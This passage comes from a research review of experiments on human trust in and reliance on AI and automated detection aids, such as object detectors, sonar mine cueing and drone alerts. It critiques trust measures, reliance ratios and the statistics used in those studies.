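Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two similar experiments with a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. This program, too, was right 80% of the time throughout, but people's estimates of its accuracy rose over the three rounds. The team's explanation is that people considered the location of a face indisputable, but adjusted their own views about which words best revealed a passage's subject. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this remains a guess. Whatever the reason, perceived accuracy can rise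 or fall while real accuracy stays the same.

### Measuring reliance by what people change

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's answers that match the system's. It exaggerates reliance, because a person who ignores the system will still agree with it whenever both are right. To avoid this, researchers ask people to answer first, then show them the system's answer and let them change their own. They then measure the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.

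Neither fraction shows whether the changes were wise. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two ratios in 2023, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them case by case:

$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers that the person corrects after correct advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by correct advice}}$$

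$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, uses both ratios alongside the agreement and switch fractions. An invented example shows how much the ratios add. Two screeners each judge 100 bags, first alone and then after seeing a detector's yes-or-no answer. Each screener initially judges 80 bags correctly, and the detector judges 85 correctly. For each screener, only the detector is right on 15 bags and only the screener is right on 10. The screener and detector agree on the other 75, and the screener keeps those answers.

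| | First screener | Second screener |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected (of 15) | 12 | 5 |
| Right first answers kept (of 10) | 7 | 0 |
| Agreement fraction | 90% | 90% |
| Switch fraction | 60% | 60% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| RSR | 0.70 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 89% | 75% |

Agreement and switching rates do not distinguish the two screeners, even though the first ends up more accurate than either she or the detector was alone, and the second would have done better without the detector.

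Researchers need both ratios because anyone can score perfectly on either one. A person who always follows the system's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never follows it has the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a milder version of this trade-off. When explanations included examples, people accepted correct advice more often than they did with explanations based on features of the case, but they rejected wrong advice less often than people who received no explanation. The RAIR alone would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

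*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Many used an older approach that counts every wrong final answer following wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already chosen that answer before seeing the advice. RAIR and RSR exclude such cases.

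Raees and Papangelis conclude in their review that trust ratings don't show whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Someone may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. They also point out weaknesses in the experiments: most recruited laypeople rather than people who do the task for a living, and about a third used simulated AI.

RAIR and RSR are difficult to use with object detectors mainly because they require an answer given before the person sees the AI's output. Screeners normally see the bag and the detector's boxes together, as did participants in the letter-search experiments, so they give no unaided answer. Asking for one would mean showing every image twice, and giving an answer first might make people more reluctant to change it. Researchers can still measure people's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI output. For AI advice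 in general, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Counting tasks need another measure, because a person can move part of the way towards the detector's number. Weight of advice is the distance from the person's first answer to their final one, divided by the distance from their first answer to the advice. The review's appendix inverts this fraction. If someone first counts nine fish, sees that the detector has marked twelve, and settles on ten, the weight of advice is (10 − 9)/(12 − 9), or 1/3.

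### Do people who trust more also rely more?

It matters whether researchers measure trust or reliance, because people who report more trust in automation do not necessarily rely on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that had recorded both, using "dependence" to mean behaviour such as following a machine's advice or using it at all. Across people, the average correlation between trust and dependence was quite low.

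Patton's dissertation reviews the same question. The average correlation between trust and dependence is 0.15 (0.13 in the discussion section), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest comes from an experiment with six people. Several others come from the same participants, so the average is based on less independent evidence than the number of correlations suggests.

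Patton also examined monitoring, or how much people watch the automation or the data behind it. Higher trust was associated with less monitoring (average correlation −0.31), and she suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. This seems premature, because the average comes from three correlations in two experiments, with 35 and 6 participants, and leaves out a study that found the opposite pattern. Patton excluded that study because it measured clicks for extra information instead of eye movements.

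*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a closer link between trust and behaviour. People's scores on a trust scale had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed AI advice, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. However, the scale also covered people's intentions, which are closer to behaviour than attitudes are in Lee and See's sequence, so we would expect a stronger correlation.

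A general tendency to trust machines may be an even worse guide to behaviour. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure complacency about automation. When the machine's reliability was constant, people who scored high for complacency detected 53% of its failures, while those who scored low detected only 19%.

Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised both trust ratings and dependence, but it raised the ratings twice as fast. This is consistent with the low correlation across people. Suppose three screeners rate their trust at 2, 4 and 6 out of 7, and follow 80%, 84% and 80% of a detector's marks. After an upgrade, each rates their trust one point higher and follows 8 percentage points more of the marks. Trust and reliance have both risen for every screener,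 but the correlation between them across the three screeners is zero before and after the upgrade.

Comparing average trust in a good and a bad detector can therefore be informative even when an individual's rating does little to predict what that person will do. But the comparison may overstate users' reaction, since their ratings seem to change more than their behaviour.

### Which part of the output do people trust?

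Trust questionnaires usually refer to "the system" as a whole, but users may trust some of a detector's outputs more than others. For example, a baggage screener may trust that a box drawn by the detector encloses something suspicious without trusting that an unmarked bag is safe. Chancey and Handley similarly distinguish between trusting a machine when it gives a signal and trusting it when it doesn't. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how much trust in one part of a machine differs from trust in the rest.

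The distinction is clearer when a program shows both what it has found and the conclusion it draws. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such programs with 705 people. A concept bottleneck model first decides whether an image shows certain features, such as a bird's striped chest or white throat, and then uses only those features to name the species. It can name the right species even when it gets one of the features wrong.

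One study asked people to tell apart two species of sparrow, and the other asked them to recognise fraudulent emails. Some participants worked alone, some saw only the model's final label, some also saw the features, and some could change the features and see the label update. Each person judged ten items, and the model's label was right for eight of them.

Average trust, measured with eight questionnaire items, did not differ significantly between the three groups that had help. But about a third of the people who could change features never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the remaining participants in both studies agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice. People changed features more often when the model had got them wrong, so seeing its mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it. But the people who chose to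 change features may also have been more sceptical from the start.

The studies did not systematically vary how accurate the features were, so they can't show how wrong features affect trust when the final label is right. Similarly, if a fish-counting program displays both its rectangles and a total, a user who sees a rectangle half off a fish might trust the rectangles less but the total just as much. A single rating of trust in "the system" would not show which of the two she was rating.

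## What counts as a divergence, worked through one experiment

To find out whether trust and performance diverge, researchers have to measure both and decide which patterns would count as a mismatch. There are four such patterns.

In the most worrying divergence, the one in the claim about trust, performance falls but trust holds. Trust can also fall while performance holds, or at least stays above the unaided baseline. Or both can fall by different amounts, as when a detector becomes a tenth less useful and its users' trust drops by half. Finally, among people who use the same detector, those who trust it more may do no better or worse than the rest. Group averages can't reveal this last pattern, because it concerns differences between individuals.

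One result can fit two patterns, depending on whether the comparison is with a perfect detector or with no detector.

### Seven versions of thirty photographs

The experiment by de Witte and colleagues at Delft University of Technology contains examples of most of these patterns. The team chose 30 clear photographs from a public aquarium collection, each showing several creatures in the water. They corrected the answer key where the original labellers had missed a fish or marked a reflection. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then counted the creatures.

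There was no real detector. The team started from the correct boxes and altered them, which gave seven versions of every photograph:

- no marks at all
- perfect boxes
- shifted boxes, which kept their size but moved in a random direction until their IoU was 0.5
- perfect dots, which were red squares of 9 by 9 pixels at the centres of the true boxes
- shifted dots, which moved as far as the shifted boxes had
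- false alarms, with enough extra boxes in random places to double the total (precision 0.5)
- missed targets, with half of the boxes deleted (recall 0.5)

The team split the photographs into three sets of ten, and 10 to 12 people counted each set in each version, or about 36 people per version. Afterwards, participants answered 12 trust questions developed by Gulati and colleagues. The team told them that the same system might one day monitor the animals or run an automatic feeder, where a wrong count could lead to a wrong portion. This gave participants a hypothetical risk to consider.

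The counting error is how far a person's answer is from the correct count, so if there are ten fish, answers of eight and twelve both have an error of two. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Marks on the photograph | Counting error | Time per photograph | Trust (scale of 1 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 ± 3.6 | 18.6 ± 17.4 s | – |
| Perfect boxes | 1.5 ± 2.7 | 17.0 ± 15.8 s | 63.7 ± 17.5 |
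| Shifted boxes | 1.3 ± 2.0 | 29.7 ± 7.3 s | 62.5 ± 16.0 |
| Perfect dots | 0.7 ± 1.8 | 15.8 ± 11.7 s | 57.7 ± 10.0 |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 ± 2.5 | 18.5 ± 16.8 s | 63.7 ± 16.4 |
| False alarms | 2.5 ± 2.7 | 21.9 ± 21.8 s | 28.8 ± 12.9 |
| Missed targets | 2.2 ± 2.2 | 17.9 ± 12.2 s | 23.9 ± 8.7 |

If the team converted the questionnaire's five-point scale linearly to run from 1 to 100, a score of 63.7 corresponds to about 3.5 on the original scale, between neutral and "agree", and 23.9 corresponds to about 1.9, roughly "disagree".

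*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, on a newer, nine-question version of the same questionnaire, an average of 2.30 or less signals too little trust and 3.61 or more signals too much. By those cutoffs, the false-alarm and missed-target groups trusted too little and everyone else trusted about the right amount. I would not rely on this result, because the cutoffs come from people who watched short videos about police face recognition or biometric payment and never used either system. The paper itself warns that scores from different studies are hard to compare. The cutoffs also don't account for how good the system is, so trust counts as about right for both perfect and misplaced boxes.

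### Slower with shifted boxes

Perfect boxes cut the average error from 3.7 to 1.5 without a significant change in time. With shifted boxes, accuracy and trust were about the same as with perfect ones, but people took 29.7 seconds per photograph instead of 17.0. That is about 75% longer than with perfect boxes and 60% longer than with no boxes. At these speeds, a worker gets through about 121 photographs an hour with shifted boxes, 194 with none and 212 with perfect boxes.

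So for boxes, the experiment supports "worse but still trusting" only in terms of speed. The team attributes the delay to people having to count more carefully when the boxes were out of place. If so, the extra time may have protected their accuracy. A screener with a queue can't always take 13 more seconds. Under a time limit, the same boxes might have caused more errors, but the experiment didn't test this.

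Shifted boxes may also look less bad to people than their score implies. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, asked 123 people which box best identified an object. They chose boxes with 1.5 or 2 times the area of the detector's box more often than the original. Doubling the area of a perfect box lowers its IoU to 0.5, the same score as the shifted boxes. The paper also cites earlier research in which crowdworkers accepted boxes with an IoU below 0.5. However, the preference for enlarged boxes may not carry over to shifted ones, because an enlarged box still contains the whole fish, while a shifted one cuts part of it off.

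### Helped by a detector they distrusted

False alarms and missed targets lowered trust sharply, but people still made smaller errors than they did unaided. The average error was 3.7 fish without boxes, and perfect boxes cut it by 2.2. With false alarms, the average error was 2.5 fish, so people kept about 55% of that gain. With missed targets, it was 2.2 fish, so they kept about 68%. Trust was 55% lower with false alarms than with perfect boxes, and 62% lower with missed targets.

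Both groups therefore distrusted the detector but still benefited from it. Their performance and trust were both lower than with perfect boxes, and trust fell further. False alarms reduced the accuracy gain by 45% and trust by 55%, a modest mismatch. The gap was wider for missed targets, which reduced the accuracy gain by 32% and trust by 62%.

These trust percentages depend on where the scale starts. Each answer scores at least 1 out of 5, so the lowest possible score would be 20 if the team reported points as a percentage of the maximum. Trust would then have fallen 80% of the way to that minimum with false alarms and 91% with missed targets. Either way, the percentages can only be compared roughly, but the direction is clear.

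False alarms also slowed people to 21.9 seconds, while missed targets did not significantly change their time. People whose detector missed targets were somewhat faster and more accurate than those whose detector gave false alarms, yet they trusted the detector slightly less. This five-point difference in trust could be due to chance.

### Better counts from dots, but no more trust

The team came up with the dots to improve the display. Boxes around fish that swim close together overlap, and the overlaps form new rectangles that a hurried person may count. People made about half as much error with perfect dots as with perfect boxes (0.7 versus 1.5), but their trust was six points lower, at 57.7. This is also a divergence, because performance improved without a rise in trust.

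Shifting the dots brought the error back up to 1.5, twice the error with perfect dots, while trust was 63.7. Accuracy also fell here while people still trusted the detector, which complicates the conclusion that only speed suffered. But the team did not report a test comparing shifted with perfect dots, and whether the shift counts as harm depends on what it is compared with, because people with shifted dots did as well as people with perfect boxes.

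Shifted dots didn't slow people the way shifted boxes did, and geometry may be part of the reason. The team had to move a box by at most a third of its width or height to lower its IoU to 0.5. A dot moved that far from the centre is still inside the fish's true box, and often on the fish. De Witte and colleagues add that people may notice a misplaced dot less readily than a misplaced box, and so be less cautious.

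### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

The claim that shifted boxes left trust intact rests on a test that found no significant difference between 63.7 and 62.5. Such a test assumes that the true difference is zero and measures how surprising the data would be if that were so. A non-significant result means that the data would not be very surprising. As *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains, this result can't show that the true difference is zero, because the calculation already assumed it.

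A confidence interval is more informative, since it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate one. With 36 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{17.5^2}{36} + \frac{16.0^2}{36}} \approx 3.95$$

and the 95% interval is the observed difference of −1.2 plus or minus about twice that, or from roughly −9 to +7 points. Shifted boxes may have lowered trust by nine points, raised it by seven, or done nothing.

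The team's cut-off for significance made a real fall in trust even easier to miss. They divided the usual 0.05 by seven to allow for the seven groups, so a result needed a *p*-value below 0.0071 to count as significant. With groups of this size, trust would have had to drop by about 11 points to meet that cut-off. A strict cut-off helps avoid reporting a difference that isn't there, but when the finding of interest is the absence of a difference, it makes that finding easier to get.

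Halsey recommends equivalence tests for this situation. Researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether a 90% interval lies entirely within that limit in both directions. For shifted and perfect boxes, the interval runs from about −8 to +5 points. Trust was therefore equivalent in the two groups if the smallest change that matters is ten points, but the data are inconclusive if it is five. Nobody set a limit beforehand, and setting one after seeing the results would let researchers choose the conclusion they wanted. A new experiment would need about 240 people per group to narrow the 95% interval to three points either side.

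The dots give somewhat stronger evidence that trust need not fall. The interval for the change from perfect to shifted dots runs from about −0.4 to +12 points, so any fall was probably small. But the perfect-dot group had the lowest trust of the four groups with the right number of marks. Some of that may be chance, which would make the shifted-dot group look more trusting by comparison.

This uncertainty doesn't affect the contrast between shifted boxes and the grosser errors. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing*, point out that two effects have to be compared directly, because they don't necessarily differ when one is significant and the other isn't. In the direct comparison, trust was about 34 points lower with false alarms than with shifted boxes (95% interval 27 to 41). So even if shifted boxes lowered trust,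 they lowered it far less than false alarms did.

In their abstract, de Witte and colleagues report "no significant impact" on accuracy or trust, but in the discussion they say that moving the boxes "does not degrade" either. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is very common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding treat it as the absence of an effect. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the effect exists but the study couldn't detect it.

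The team based its group sizes on earlier research into crdowdsourcing. *How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2016) found that about 10 or 11 workers per task is best for combining people's answers into a good joint answer. That may be far too few to detect a modest change in trust.

### Thirty-six people or 360 answers

Trust scores come one to a person. Counts come ten to a person, which creates a different difficulty. In the thesis version, de Witte and colleagues give the formula for their test:

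$$t = \frac{\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between two averages, *s* is a standard deviation and *n* is the size of each group. For perfect dots against perfect boxes, *t* is about 1.5 if *n* counts people (36) and about 4.6 if *n* counts answers (360). To pass the team's cut-off, *t* has to exceed roughly 2.7. The team seem to have counted each answer separately, since they report the difference as significant and their standard deviation for unaided errors covers all answers.

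Makin and Orban de Xivry call this inflating the units of analysis. Ten answers from one careless person are not ten independent pieces of evidence about a display. But using 36 with these standard deviations is too pessimistic, because a person's average over ten photographs varies less than a single answer does. The truth lies somewhere between. If *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two answers from the same person, a standard correction gives the equivalent number of independent answers:

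$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation is 0.2, which is only a guess, 360 answers carry about as much information as 129 independent ones. On that assumption, people shown false alarms were still significantly less accurate than people shown perfect boxes, but the difference was no longer significant for people whose detector missed targets. Both groups still did significantly better than people with no marks, so the finding that people were helped by a detector they distrusted still holds. The advantage of perfect dots over perfect boxes would be only just significant.

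The same correction makes the effect of shifted boxes on accuracy less certain. The interval for the change in error runs from about −0.6 to +0.1 fish if every answer is treated as independent, but from about −1.3 to +0.9 fish if only people are. An increase in error of almost one fish would be large compared with the 2.2-fish reduction from perfect boxes.

The spread of the times for shifted boxes is also odd. In every other condition the standard deviation is between 68% and 100% of the average, as expected when a few people pause partway through. With shifted boxes it is 25%, even though these were the slowest answers, and slow answers usually vary more. The table may be missing a digit, the team may have treated very long times differently in this group, or something in the survey may have delayed everyone equally. As published, the slowdown is large enough to be significant even with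 only 36 observations per group. But it is the only evidence that shifted boxes made people worse, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### What people compare a detector with

Each participant in the fish experiment saw one kind of mark. Someone who saw only shifted boxes may have assumed that this is how detectors draw boxes, and rated them accordingly.

Ratings from separate groups can mislead badly when each group has its own idea of what is normal. In an experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced that result to a confusing response scale, and it reversed when they replaced the scale with a slider. But even with the slider, one group rated −2 as larger than another group rated 2, a mistake nobody who saw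 both numbers would make. Presumably only −2 brought negative numbers to mind.

People who see several versions of a system may therefore rate misplaced marks more harshly. In *Investigating the relationships between user behaviors and tracking factors on task performance* (Gottsacker, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), 18 people searched a simulated desert scene for figures with red armbands. A headset drew a red diamond above each correct figure, shifted sideways by 0, 1 or 2 degrees. Everyone used all three settings and rated them afterwards. Trust fell significantly with each extra degree.

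Performance didn't always fall when trust did. The team told participants to search by the diamonds alone, by the armbands alone, by the diamonds with a check of the armbands, or by the armbands with a check of the diamonds. Errors rose significantly with misplacement only when people used the diamonds alone. With the other three methods, trust fell while performance stayed roughly the same, though with 18 participants a small rise in errors could easily have gone undetected.

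The two experiments differ in how many versions each person saw, and also in how easy it was to tell what a misplaced marker referred to. The figures were ten metres away in groups of three, and at that distance a 2-degree shift is about 35 centimetres, enough to put a diamond closer to the wrong figure. In the fish experiment, it is usually clear which fish a shifted box marks. To separate the explanations, someone would have to repeat the fish experiment and have each person see and rate both perfect and shifted boxes.

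### One rating after ten photographs

Participants rated their trust only once, after three to five minutes of counting. Their trust in crooked boxes may have dropped at the first photograph and recovered by the tenth, or it may still have been falling when they took the survey. The team also didn't ask how much participants trusted the detector before they saw any marks.

The experiment tested each kind of error at only one level. Half of the boxes were false, half of the fish had no box, or every box had an IoU of 0.5. The design did not ensure that these errors were equally severe. An IoU of 0.5 is the usual threshold for a correct detection, while a fish counter that misses half of the fish is clearly failing. Boxes shifted to an IoU of 0.2 might have destroyed trust, and missing one fish in twenty might not have affected it. The team's advice that developers put F1 ahead of IoU therefore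 goes further than a comparison of one level of each error can support.

### Do people judge the detector by their own success?

De Witte and colleagues propose that trust collapsed because people judge the detector largely by how well they think they themselves did. Their evidence is that the two groups that trusted the detector least were also the least accurate of the groups with marks.

Across the six groups with marks, average error and average trust correlate at about −0.80. But the groups form two clusters, four with low errors and high trust and two with higher errors and low trust. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that clusters like these can produce a strong correlation by themselves. Within each cluster, the relation is reversed. In the high-trust cluster, the group with perfect dots was the most accurate but trusted its marks least. In the low-trust cluster, the group with false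 alarms made more errors than the other group but trusted its marks slightly more.

People also had no obvious way to know how well they had done. The published procedure mentions no feedback, and the team didn't ask participants to judge their own counts.

They could, however, see the detector's mistakes, and the error figures show that many of them did. The team suggests that people with shifted boxes may have just counted boxes, but people with false alarms or missed targets can't all have done so. Someone who counts boxes is off by the number of fish when there are twice as many boxes as fish, and by half that number when there are half as many. If everyone had counted boxes, the average errors of 2.5 and 2.2 would require about 2.5 fish per photograph in the false-alarm condition and 4.4 in the missed-target condition, but both conditions used the same photographs. Many participants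 must have checked the boxes against the fish, and they would have found empty boxes or unmarked fish within seconds. Seeing these mistakes may have lowered their trust, whatever they thought of their own counts.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing everyone the same boxes, then telling a random half that their counts were mostly right and the other half that theirs were mostly wrong. If people judge the detector by their own success, those told they did well should trust it more. In another version, false alarms and missed targets could cancel out, so that counting the boxes gives the right total. If trust still collapsed, that would suggest the visible mistakes were responsible. In both versions, participants should estimate their own error after each photograph. Those estimates would show whether people who think they did well trust the detector more, and the actual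 errors would show what the published group averages can't, whether people who trust it more do better.

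## Performance and trust in other detection tasks

Researchers have measured both performance and trust in tasks as different as mine hunting and face matching. Trust rose and fell with performance in some of these tasks but not in others. One important difference between the studies is how accurate the aid was compared with its users. Some aids were no more accurate than a student with a little practice, while others were more accurate than most of the people who used them.

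### Mines on the seabed

Navies look for mines in sonar images of the seabed, using software that marks suspicious objects for the operator. Developers usually set this software to miss few mines, which makes it raise many false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested how these false alarms affect users.

Seventy people recruited from a university judged whether sonar images contained a mine. Half of the images did. Participants completed two blocks of images alone and two with a simulated detector that drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The detector was right on 83% of images in both aided blocks, but the mix of errors differed. In one block, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. In the other, it raised false alarms on 24% of the images without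 a mine and missed 10% of the mines.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the setting with few false alarms and the one with many. Accuracy was also about the same, at 81% and 82% respectively.

Whether the detector helped at all is less clear, because the answer depends on the baseline. People judged 70% of images correctly in the first unaided block and 84% in the second, presumably because they were still learning the task during the first. The detector seems to have added 11 or 12 percentage points over the first block, but it added nothing over the second, which Knocton's team considers the fairer baseline. Sensitivity (*d′*) with the setting that raised many false alarms was significantly lower than in the second unaided block, but not significantly lower than with the other setting.

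Before each aided block, the team told half of the participants whether the detector's false-alarm rate was high or low, and gave them the percentage. These participants trusted the detector somewhat more than the others did, but they were not significantly better at finding mines.

The explanation also overstated how often the detector raised false alarms. According to the script, it would do so on 24% or 12% "of the trials", but those were percentages of the images without a mine. The true rates were 12% or 6% of all images. People apparently still trusted the detector more after hearing the explanation.

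Knowing the rate did change how people answered. Those who didn't know it became more willing to report a mine when the detector was set to raise more false alarms, although mines were no more common than before. This group's trust ratings did not change. People who knew the rate answered much the same way in both blocks.

Knocton and colleagues had expected more false alarms to reduce trust, because a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss. But their participants were novices who got no feedback in the main blocks. They may often have been unable to tell a false alarm from a mine, in which case the false alarm would not have lowered their trust.

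### Equal trust, different behaviour

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by making misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid tended either to miss collisions or to raise false alarms, and trust fell by a similar amount in both cases.

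How people used the aid depended heavily on which error it made. Jackson's team measured compliance, which means acting on a warning, separately from reliance, used here in the narrow sense of not acting when there is no warning. Compliance was higher with the aid that tended to miss collisions, and reliance was higher with the one that tended to raise false alarms.

Both reactions make sense: heeding warnings from an aid that rarely raises false alarms, and feeling reassured when an aid that rarely misses anything gives no warning. Someone who saw only the trust ratings would have concluded that people treated the two aids alike. The experiment provides evidence about trust and behaviour, but not about how well people avoided collisions.

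The fish counters also had similarly low trust in detectors that drew extra boxes and detectors that left fish unmarked. These experiments give little reason to think that false alarms damage trust much more than misses do, at least when people can see both.

### Trained operators through a night without sleep

Students in a laboratory may react differently from people who do the job professionally. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty military personnel with formal training in finding threats on the seabed. Each operator searched long sonar scans in four sessions while staying awake for about 24 hours, and wore a movement-recording wristband so that the team could check for naps.

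Operators worked without help in one of the first two of four sessions. In the other three, dashed circles marked objects that might be the type they were looking for, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. The circles' accuracy is secret, but it was the same in all three sessions and matched that of systems in military use.

When rested, operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the circles and 78.7% without them. The team used a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that there is no difference. The data were about 5.5 times as likely if the circles had no effect as if they had one. This is moderate evidence, and the measure is coarse. Each scan contained only five main targets, so one miss lowered an operator's score by 20 percentage points.

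Performance did not get worse overnight. Operators still found between 78% and 81% of the main targets, and they finished faster, in 73 minutes in the last session compared with 103 minutes when they first used the circles. Their false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 73%. (These rates look alarming, but they exclude the large stretches of seabed that operators correctly passed over.)

Trust in the circles fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, even though performance held steady. Ratings of distrust, which covered feelings such as suspicion and wariness, did not change. Operators used the circles in much the same way all night, accepting roughly 80% of the correct ones and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

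Operators also rated their confidence in each object they reported, from 1 to 5. The average for correct finds stayed near 3.6, but as operators tired, the average for false alarms rose from 2.11 in the rested sessions to 2.46 in the last one. This matters because commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate a possible threat.

Smith and colleagues attribute the loss of trust mostly to fatigue. However, the operators had also spent more time with an imperfect aid by the end of the night, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. No one worked without the circles while tired, so the circles may have helped tired operators even though they didn't help rested ones. The researchers doubt this, because trained operators in one of their earlier experiments kept up their performance through a similar night without circles.

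### A difference that the questionnaires missed

The US Army has also studied trust among tired professionals. For *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) recruited 22 trained drone operators, most of whom came to the laboratory after a duty day of more than 12 hours. On a simulated one-hour mission, software alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, and they checked whether each vehicle was there. The software was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% for the other 11.

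The less accurate software made three times as many errors, yet neither trust questionnaire showed a difference between the groups. (The test statistic published for one questionnaire, 3.0, doesn't fit its *p*-value of 0.77, but 0.30 would, so the authors probably misplaced a decimal point.) The team had hoped for a difference of about one standard deviation but found one of less than 0.2 standard deviations.

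Answers to individual statements did differ. Operators with the better software agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves. The gap between the two groups was also widest among the most tired operators. But both findings could easily be due to chance, because the team had many statements to choose from, and dividing 22 people by both accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves about four in each group.

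The team published no results on the operators' performance, so the experiment can't show whether performance and trust diverged. With 11 people in each group, it was likely to detect only a very large difference in trust. The pandemic kept the team from recruiting the 34 people it wanted.

### Advice that gets worse partway through

In most of these experiments, the aid's accuracy stayed the same while a person worked with a given version. Real detectors can deteriorate, for example when a camera lens gets dirty. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), by psychologists at Paderborn University, reports what happened when advice got worse and then recovered.

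The 131 participants either sorted coloured shapes into two categories or decided whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They first classified 216 images alone. On another day, they classified the images again with advice that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had written. The advice had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 images. The chance then dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

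Sensitivity fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was poor, then returned to 2.0. People reported less trust and more distrust at the end of the poor stretch than before it, so performance and trust fell together. The article's abstract reverses these two changes in trust and distrust, but the results and discussion sections both report that trust fell.

To test whether a warning would help, the researchers told half of the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, and gave the others a more neutral introduction. Sensitivity rose by 0.85 over the unaided session in the warned group and by 0.89 in the other group, so the warning brought no benefit. Warned participants gained slightly less from correct advice and showed no clear sign of resisting wrong advice better.

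People who reported more trust gained more when the advice was right, but they also lost more when it was wrong. Whether they do better overall should therefore depend on how often the advice is right.

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025) examines automation that stops working rather than automation that gives bad advice. Despite the title, the participants were students, and the analysis included 19 of them. They used a joystick to keep a crosshair on a target while automation handled three other jobs, such as watching for warning lights. In some of the six-minute runs, the automation failed for one, two or three separate minutes, and the students had to do those jobs themselves.

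Steering and trust both got worse, but at different points. One minute of failure lowered trust significantly, and further failures did not lower it significantly more. Steering was significantly worse only when the automation failed for two minutes or more. Trust ratings alone would therefore have shown the effect of the first failure but not the growing harm to steering from later ones. With 19 people, though, the exact point at which a change becomes significant is not very reliable.

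The students did all the steering in this task, which was not a detection task. They steered worse because they had other things to do, not because they had relied on wrong information from a machine. The article also cites an experiment by Fenn on baggage screening, which is closer to the subject of this report. In that experiment, the degree of automation changed how much people depended on the system but not how much they said they trusted it.

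### Markers in the wrong place

The closest comparison for badly placed boxes is the augmented reality desert search by Gottsacker and colleagues. Trust in the red diamonds fell with each extra degree of misplacement, but errors rose only when people relied on the diamonds alone. In a second experiment with the same 18 people, the diamonds jittered around the correct position by up to 1 or 2 degrees instead of staying offset to one side.

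Trust fell with each increase in jitter. The effect on performance was weaker and less consistent. When people relied on the diamonds alone, they selected significantly more wrong figures with up to 1 degree of jitter than with none. The difference between 2 degrees and none was not significant, which is odd if jitter causes errors. With the other three search methods, jitter did not significantly affect errors.

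Gottsacker and colleagues conclude that misplacement affected trust ratings more than it affected performance. The fish counters showed the opposite pattern, slowing down when boxes were out of place but not reporting significantly less trust.

The study's design may explain part of the gap between trust and performance. The researchers told people which search method to use, so people who lost trust in the diamonds could not start checking them more often or ignoring them.

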